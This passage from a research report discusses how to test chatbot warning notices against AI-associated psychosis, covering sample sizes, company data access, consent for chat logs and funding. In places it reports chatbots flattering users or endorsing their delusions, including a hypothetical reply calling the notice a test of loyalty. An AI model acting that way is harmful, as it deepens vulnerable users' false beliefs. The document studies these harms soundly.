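
The interviewer can take the warning away and ask what it said, whom it was for and what the reader would do next. This reveals more than asking "Is this clear?", because readers may say yes just to be polite. If each reader sees two wordings, half can see one first and half the other, so that the order doesn't favour either version.

The test readers should include heavy users who have come to no harm, people who have had psychosis, relatives, and people who find English hard to read. They should also include people who have recovered from AI-associated delusions, who can describe when the warning might have stopped them and what their chatbot would have told them about it. Hindsight will bias these answers, because someone who now knows that his discovery was false may overestimate how ready he was to doubt it at the time.

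Going back over the episode could also upset them or revive the belief. The interviewer should not ask anyone to reopen old chats, and a clinician should be available that day and the next.

If a misreading affects one reader in ten, thirty interviews have a 96% chance of revealing at least one case. The chance falls to 79% if it affects one in twenty, and to 26% if it affects one in a hundred. Thirty interviews are therefore likely to reveal common misreadings but miss rare ones, which may be the dangerous ones.

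If a user pastes the notice into the conversation, the chatbot will respond to it too. Researchers can test its response without participants by adding the notice and a question such as "Why am I seeing this?" to recorded delusional conversations. If the chatbot replies that the notice is a test of the user's loyalty, the company has to fix the chatbot before trying the notice on people.

### Measure beliefs and behaviour

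In the label experiments described earlier, people remembered an identity label almost perfectly and warnings about flattery lowered their trust, but their judgement barely changed. Those labels would have looked successful in a trial that measured only trust and recall.

A better trial would follow people for four weeks while they used an ordinary chatbot for their own plans and ideas. One group would see the notice, one would see "Take a break?" and one would see nothing. Each week, participants would rate their confidence in several claims that the chatbot had supported, some true and some false. If confidence fell by ten points in the false claims and two in the true ones, the notice would have helped people tell them apart, but if it fell by ten in both, the notice would only have made people suspicious.

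To measure behaviour, researchers could ask each participant at the start to name a decision they are weighing, such as leaving a job. A month later, researchers could ask whether the participant had discussed it with anyone and, with permission, check with that person. They could also track sleep with a wristband, which can be more reliable than asking participants to remember how they slept.

The trial should leave out people who are currently psychotic or manic, at least at first. This makes the trial safer but its results less relevant to the people in most danger. Reiter notes in *AI in Healthcare* (2026) that most trials of chatbot harm in health conversations use people pretending to be patients. He cites one exception, in which 100 real patients used a Google system to prepare for a medical appointment, so studies with real patients are possible.

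### How many people a trial needs

Trials usually aim for 5% significance and 80% power. The first means that a useless notice would appear to have an effect in only 5% of trials. The second means that a trial would detect a real effect of the chosen size 80% of the time. For an outcome measured on a scale,

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

where 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the two conventions. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, with rates p₁ and p₂ in the two groups,

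people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Effect the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Belief changes by d = 0.2 | 393 |
| Belief changes by d = 0.15 | About 700 |
| Belief changes by d = 0.09 | About 1,940 |
| The share who consult someone rises from 20% to 25% | About 1,090 |
| Weekly signs of psychosis or mania fall from 0.07% to 0.0525% of users | About 314,000 |
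| First psychotic episodes in a year fall from 25 to about 19 per 100,000 people | About 880,000 |

An effect of 0.15 is a sensible target because the main study of flattery warnings treated it as the smallest benefit worth having. That study's best estimate was only 0.09, and detecting an effect that small would require nearly three times as many people.

The figure of 700 per group depends on the dropout rate and the study design. If one participant in five drops out, researchers have to recruit about 870 per group. If they test two notices against no notice and tighten the significance level to allow for the extra comparison, they need about 850 per group before allowing for dropouts. Measuring beliefs at the start as well as the end would reduce the original 700 to about 360 if the two measurements have a correlation of 0.7.

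A trial of this size cannot show that the notice is safe. If none of the 700 people who saw it came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 230. That upper limit is very little reassurance for a notice shown to hundreds of millions of people.

### Why only the companies can test for rare harm

A trial would need about 628,000 people to detect a one-quarter fall in signs of psychosis or mania, about fifty times as many as the French trial of personal conversations with AI. Even then, only about 220 people would be flagged in the group without the notice, compared with 165 in the group with it.

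The trial would probably need to be larger. Suppose only a quarter of the people flagged by the company's detector truly show these signs, and the notice helps a quarter of those. The flagged rate would then fall by only about 6%, because the notice wouldn't reduce false alarms. Detecting that drop would require roughly 5.6 million people per group.

A university can't recruit that many people, but 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users is about 9 million. Comparing two groups of that size could reveal a change of about 5% in either direction. So only chatbot makers, or researchers with access to their data, can test whether a notice affects rare, severe harm.

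Even a company would struggle to measure the notice's effect on illness. Suppose that chatbots contribute to one in ten first psychotic episodes and that the notice prevents a quarter of those. First episodes would fall by 2.5%, and a trial would have to follow about 99 million people per group for a year to detect that drop. The company would also need the participants' medical records, which it doesn't have.

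Chat messages are a poor substitute for those records. If a user learns from the notice to keep his beliefs to himself, the detector will classify him as healthy. If he moves to a more agreeable chatbot, he will disappear from the data. Researchers should therefore analyze all users in the groups they were randomly assigned to, including those who leave, and interview a random sample from each group.

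Checking the results too often makes a false success more likely. If the notice does nothing and the team tests for a benefit five times during the trial, stopping at the first result that reaches 5% significance, it will wrongly announce a success about 14% of the time. The team should therefore apply a stricter standard at each check before claiming a benefit. It can pause for suspected harm on weaker evidence, because a needless pause does little harm. In drug trials, an outside committee makes these decisions and sees results that the people running the trial do not. A chatbot company could set up a similar committee.

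Outsiders can get access in several ways, including joint projects with the company. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes one with the MIT Media Lab, which included the four-week trial of 981 people discussed earlier. This route is quick, but the company chooses its partners and can end the arrangement.

Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. The records would include cases in which the pattern of use looked worrying but nobody reported harm, since these might reveal early signs of harm. They also ask companies to publish their safety experiments whatever the result.

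A law could make researchers' access less dependent on companies' goodwill. The proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would give independent researchers ways to study social media platforms. Senator Chris Coons, who co-leads it, was developing a similar bill for AI companies in September 2025, according to *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* (2025). Prinstein, a psychologist who had testified to the Senate about chatbots, supported the idea.

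The page for families needs a different trial, because no company controls who reads it. Researchers could randomly choose which clinics hand it out, then ask whether relatives raised the subject and whether the person saw a doctor. Families at the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information than a family recruited independently. With 50 families per clinic and a typical correlation of 0.02 between them, each group would need about 1,400 families from 28 clinics, almost double the 700 needed otherwise.

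### Keep checking after release

A notice that works at first may later fail because users stop noticing it or because a model update changes the chatbot's replies. The company can detect this only if it continues to withhold the notice from some randomly chosen users. Once the notice has a clear benefit, withholding it is hard to defend, so the company should instead compare two wordings or two intervals between notices.

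Click counts are easy to misread. If fewer people press "Find someone to talk to", users may need less help or may have learned to ignore the button. A short survey can distinguish between these explanations. The company should also record which model each user had, so that it can tell whether users have started ignoring the warning or the chatbot has become worse.

### Five studies and the questions they would answer

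Testing warnings will not fill the larger gaps in the evidence about mental health. Only seven of the 119 articles in the review by Diel and colleagues focus on AI-associated psychosis, and that literature is mostly conceptual. The table matches five kinds of study to the questions they could answer.

| Study | Question | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow people from before they become heavy users | Does heavy use come before the symptoms or after them? | A large psychosis project starts in March 2027, but its announcement does not mention chatbots |
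| Link chat logs to clinical records | What changes in the conversations as someone becomes ill? | Two Californian universities have begun work |
| Collect reports of harm, as regulators do for drugs | Which harms are new, and which products do they involve? | Voluntary projects and news databases |
| Compare patients before and after model updates | Does changing the chatbot change how many people get worse? | Hospital records hint at a pattern but cannot show cause |
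| Ask every psychiatric patient about chatbots | How do harmed users differ from unharmed ones? | A questionnaire is in development |

**Following people over time** would help most in establishing whether chatbot use causes psychosis, but psychosis is rare. At about 25 first episodes per 100,000 adults a year, a study of 10,000 adults would include only 12 or 13 in five years. Recruiting from clinics for people with early symptoms is more practical. Roughly one in five of these patients develops a psychotic disorder within about three years, so 500 patients would yield around 100 cases. Researchers would need to record chatbot use every few months, preferably with data from the app, because a patient who has just been in hospital may not remember whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first.

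King's College London's *New research aims to untangle the causes and outcomes of psychosis* announces DELTA, a project that could help supply the missing evidence. The research charity Wellcome is funding it for five years, and teams in Britain, India, Nigeria and Trinidad will combine 14 data resources to study how risks build up over a lifetime. Adding questions about chatbots to the resources still collecting data would cost little compared with starting a new cohort.

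Researchers can also study the effects of chatbot use by asking people to stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. People in the 14-day group became less lonely than those in the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI (p = 0.02). The 14-day group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

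Most participants used AI mainly for work, and some wrote that they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot. The p-values provide only moderately strong evidence, and participants knew whether they had given up AI. The trial also provides no evidence about delusions. Its design is still valuable because it randomly assigns who uses AI without giving anyone a more harmful chatbot.

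**Linking chat logs to clinical records** could show whether a patient's first delusional message came before or after the first symptoms recorded in their notes. The University of California San Francisco (UCSF) is running such a study with Stanford. By autumn 2026, the team was inviting patients at its psychiatric clinics to send in their chat logs, according to the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* The researchers will compare logs from people with depression, mania, psychosis and other illnesses.

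Logs can also show harm that isn't visible in any single reply. Sarma mentions a patient with health anxiety who describes the same ache to ChatGPT 20 times a day. Each answer is sensible and reassuring, but the repetition may be making the anxiety worse.

Sarma hopes to find markers that predict a crisis, which companies could use to restrict access or alert a child's parents. A marker that works among psychiatric patients could still produce mostly false alarms among ordinary users, for the reasons given in the previous section. The study also depends on patients agreeing to share their chats, which the most suspicious patients probably won't do.

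**A reporting system** would pick up harms that nobody thought to study. An August 2025 article in Psychiatric Times found no systematic monitoring of chatbot harms, so its cases had to come from searches of news stories and academic databases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* also drew its cases from the press. Reiter points out that governments don't require anyone to report chatbot incidents, and that most people have never heard of the voluntary databases.

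The OECD's incident monitor is not a clinical system. *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) covers psychosis, several suicides and a murder in one entry, with an AI-written explanation of why they count as an incident. A doctor could not use the entry to work out what happened to any one patient.

*Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint, is a better starting point. It defines such an event as an unintended bad outcome during or after the use of a digital system, without assuming that the system caused it. It sorts events by type of problem, likely mechanism, severity, user vulnerability and system features. A reporting form could use these five headings and add the model's name, the date and whether the user had been sleeping.

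Drug regulators look for products that attract an unusually large share of one complaint. Suppose 60 of 400 reports about one chatbot mention delusions (15%), compared with 90 of 1,800 reports about all the others (5%). That difference would justify investigating the first chatbot. But the reports can't be used to estimate a user's risk, and one newspaper story could prompt a hundred of them in a week.

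**Comparisons around model updates** use changes that companies make anyway. If an update reaches one country a month before another, researchers can use the second country to estimate what would have happened in the first without it. Bergson and colleagues had no such comparison, so they can't say whether GPT-4o caused the cases that followed its release.

One hospital system sees too few cases to show whether an update changed their rate. Vanderbilt recorded 28 in 40 months. To detect a halving of the rate with 80% power, researchers would need about 47 cases from before the update. Vanderbilt would take more than five years to record that many, and researchers would then need another five years of records from after the update. Twenty systems of the same size would need about three and a half months of records before the update and the same after. They would all have to ask about chatbots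 in the same way throughout, because a newspaper story that prompted doctors to ask more often could otherwise be mistaken for the effect of an update.

**Routine questions about chatbot use in psychiatric care** would make all the other studies easier. Bergson and colleagues support them. Olisaeloka and colleagues do too, and would ask whenever a patient has new psychosis, unstable mood or behavioural problems. Asking every patient would be better for research, because patients who use chatbots without trouble would provide the missing comparison group.

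Sarma's team is developing a questionnaire, with some questions taken from screening for gambling problems, such as whether the person has tried to stop and failed. Others ask whether the person can still complete tasks without a chatbot, prefers it to family and friends, or believes it over human experts. Sarma stresses that no single answer is necessarily a problem. The team will have to check the scores against clinical interviews, because many healthy people would say yes when asked whether the chatbot has genuine feelings.

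### Who is paying and organising

The most visible funding has come from OpenAI, whose *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications before it closed. Single grants ranged from $5,000 to $100,000, according to Opportunity Desk (2025). The largest grant would pay for a study of one clinic or a modest experiment. Testing for rare harm would require 628,000 people, and the same grant would provide about 16 cents for each of them.

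The AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new alliance of psychologists and campaigners, held its first conference in North Carolina on 19 and 20 October 2026 (coalition announcement, *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda*, 2026). SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) reports that participants agreed on seven urgent research areas, including mental illness, dependency and child development. They also plan shared research infrastructure, coordinated funding and a continually updated literature review. The coalition has yet to show that it can pay for a large trial.

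Health bodies have also called for more monitoring. EMJ's *Experts Urge Global Recognition of AI as Public Mental Health Concern* describes a January 2026 workshop whose recommendations cover general-purpose chatbots as well as mental health products. SmarterArticles reports that a July position paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry* called for comparative trials and standardised safety tests. Neither the workshop nor the paper included a budget for these measures.

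### Whom researchers may put at risk

No researcher may randomly assign people to a chatbot that endorses their delusions. The harm could include suicide, and the study would produce a result only if participants lost touch with reality. People in that state can't properly exercise their right to withdraw, and they might not recover when the experiment ends.

Researchers can ethically assign people to a measure that might protect them, such as a notice, a more careful chatbot or two weeks without AI. The comparison group can use the product as it is sold, as long as nobody knows whether the notice works. All groups must get the same crisis help. If researchers read messages during the trial, they should decide beforehand who will respond to threats of suicide or violence and how quickly.

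Companies already test changes on users who have agreed only to the terms of service. For a test of a mild notice, an ethics board might reasonably accept a general announcement and a way to opt out, since asking each of 18 million people for consent would be impractical and would alert them to the test. But researchers need explicit consent to read someone's chats or link them to medical records.

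### Consent and privacy for chat logs

Someone in the middle of a delusion may hand over thousands of messages because he wants scientists to see his discovery. Researchers should check that he understands the request, ask for his consent again after he has recovered, and let him withdraw the logs without giving a reason. When a user has died, relatives may be the only people who can offer the logs, but they may not know what the user would have wanted.

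Logs also describe people who never agreed to share their information. A wife's affair or a colleague's illness may appear in them, and removing names may not hide who these people are. A delusion can also identify the user, for example if a newspaper has covered his claim to have invented a new kind of physics. Moore and colleagues had ethics approval, removed identifying details before their analysis and decided not to release the logs in full. The Human Line Project removed identifiers from the logs that came through it before the researchers saw them.

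Because of this protection, other scientists can't fully check the results. A reasonable compromise would be a secure computer system on which approved researchers can analyse the logs but not copy them. Researchers should also state in the consent form whether a company may use the findings to build detectors, because a patient who wants to help doctors may not want his messages to help a company decide which users to cut off.

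### Researchers paid by the companies they study

OpenAI gave Moore's team a gift, and both OpenAI and Google let the team use their models for free. The work also received public money and support from Stanford HAI, a university institute. The paper still sharply criticized conversations that mostly involved an OpenAI model, so company support doesn't guarantee a favorable result.

OpenAI's influence on which studies happen is harder to see. A panel of its researchers and experts chose which of the 1,000 applications to fund, and the company asked for work that could inform its own safety efforts. A proposal to build a better test fits that request more easily than a proposal to count the people ChatGPT has harmed. Companies could instead pay into an independently controlled fund. Whoever pays, researchers should publish their plan before they see the data and keep the right to publish the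 results.

Campaign groups have their own interests. The coalition's founders include Fairplay, which lobbies for laws on chatbots and already describes AI as a threat to children. SmarterArticles lists the Social Media Victims Law Center, which is suing OpenAI, among the groups at the conference. These groups may bring in families whom universities would never reach, but a study they help design needs the same published plan and outside checks as one that OpenAI pays for.
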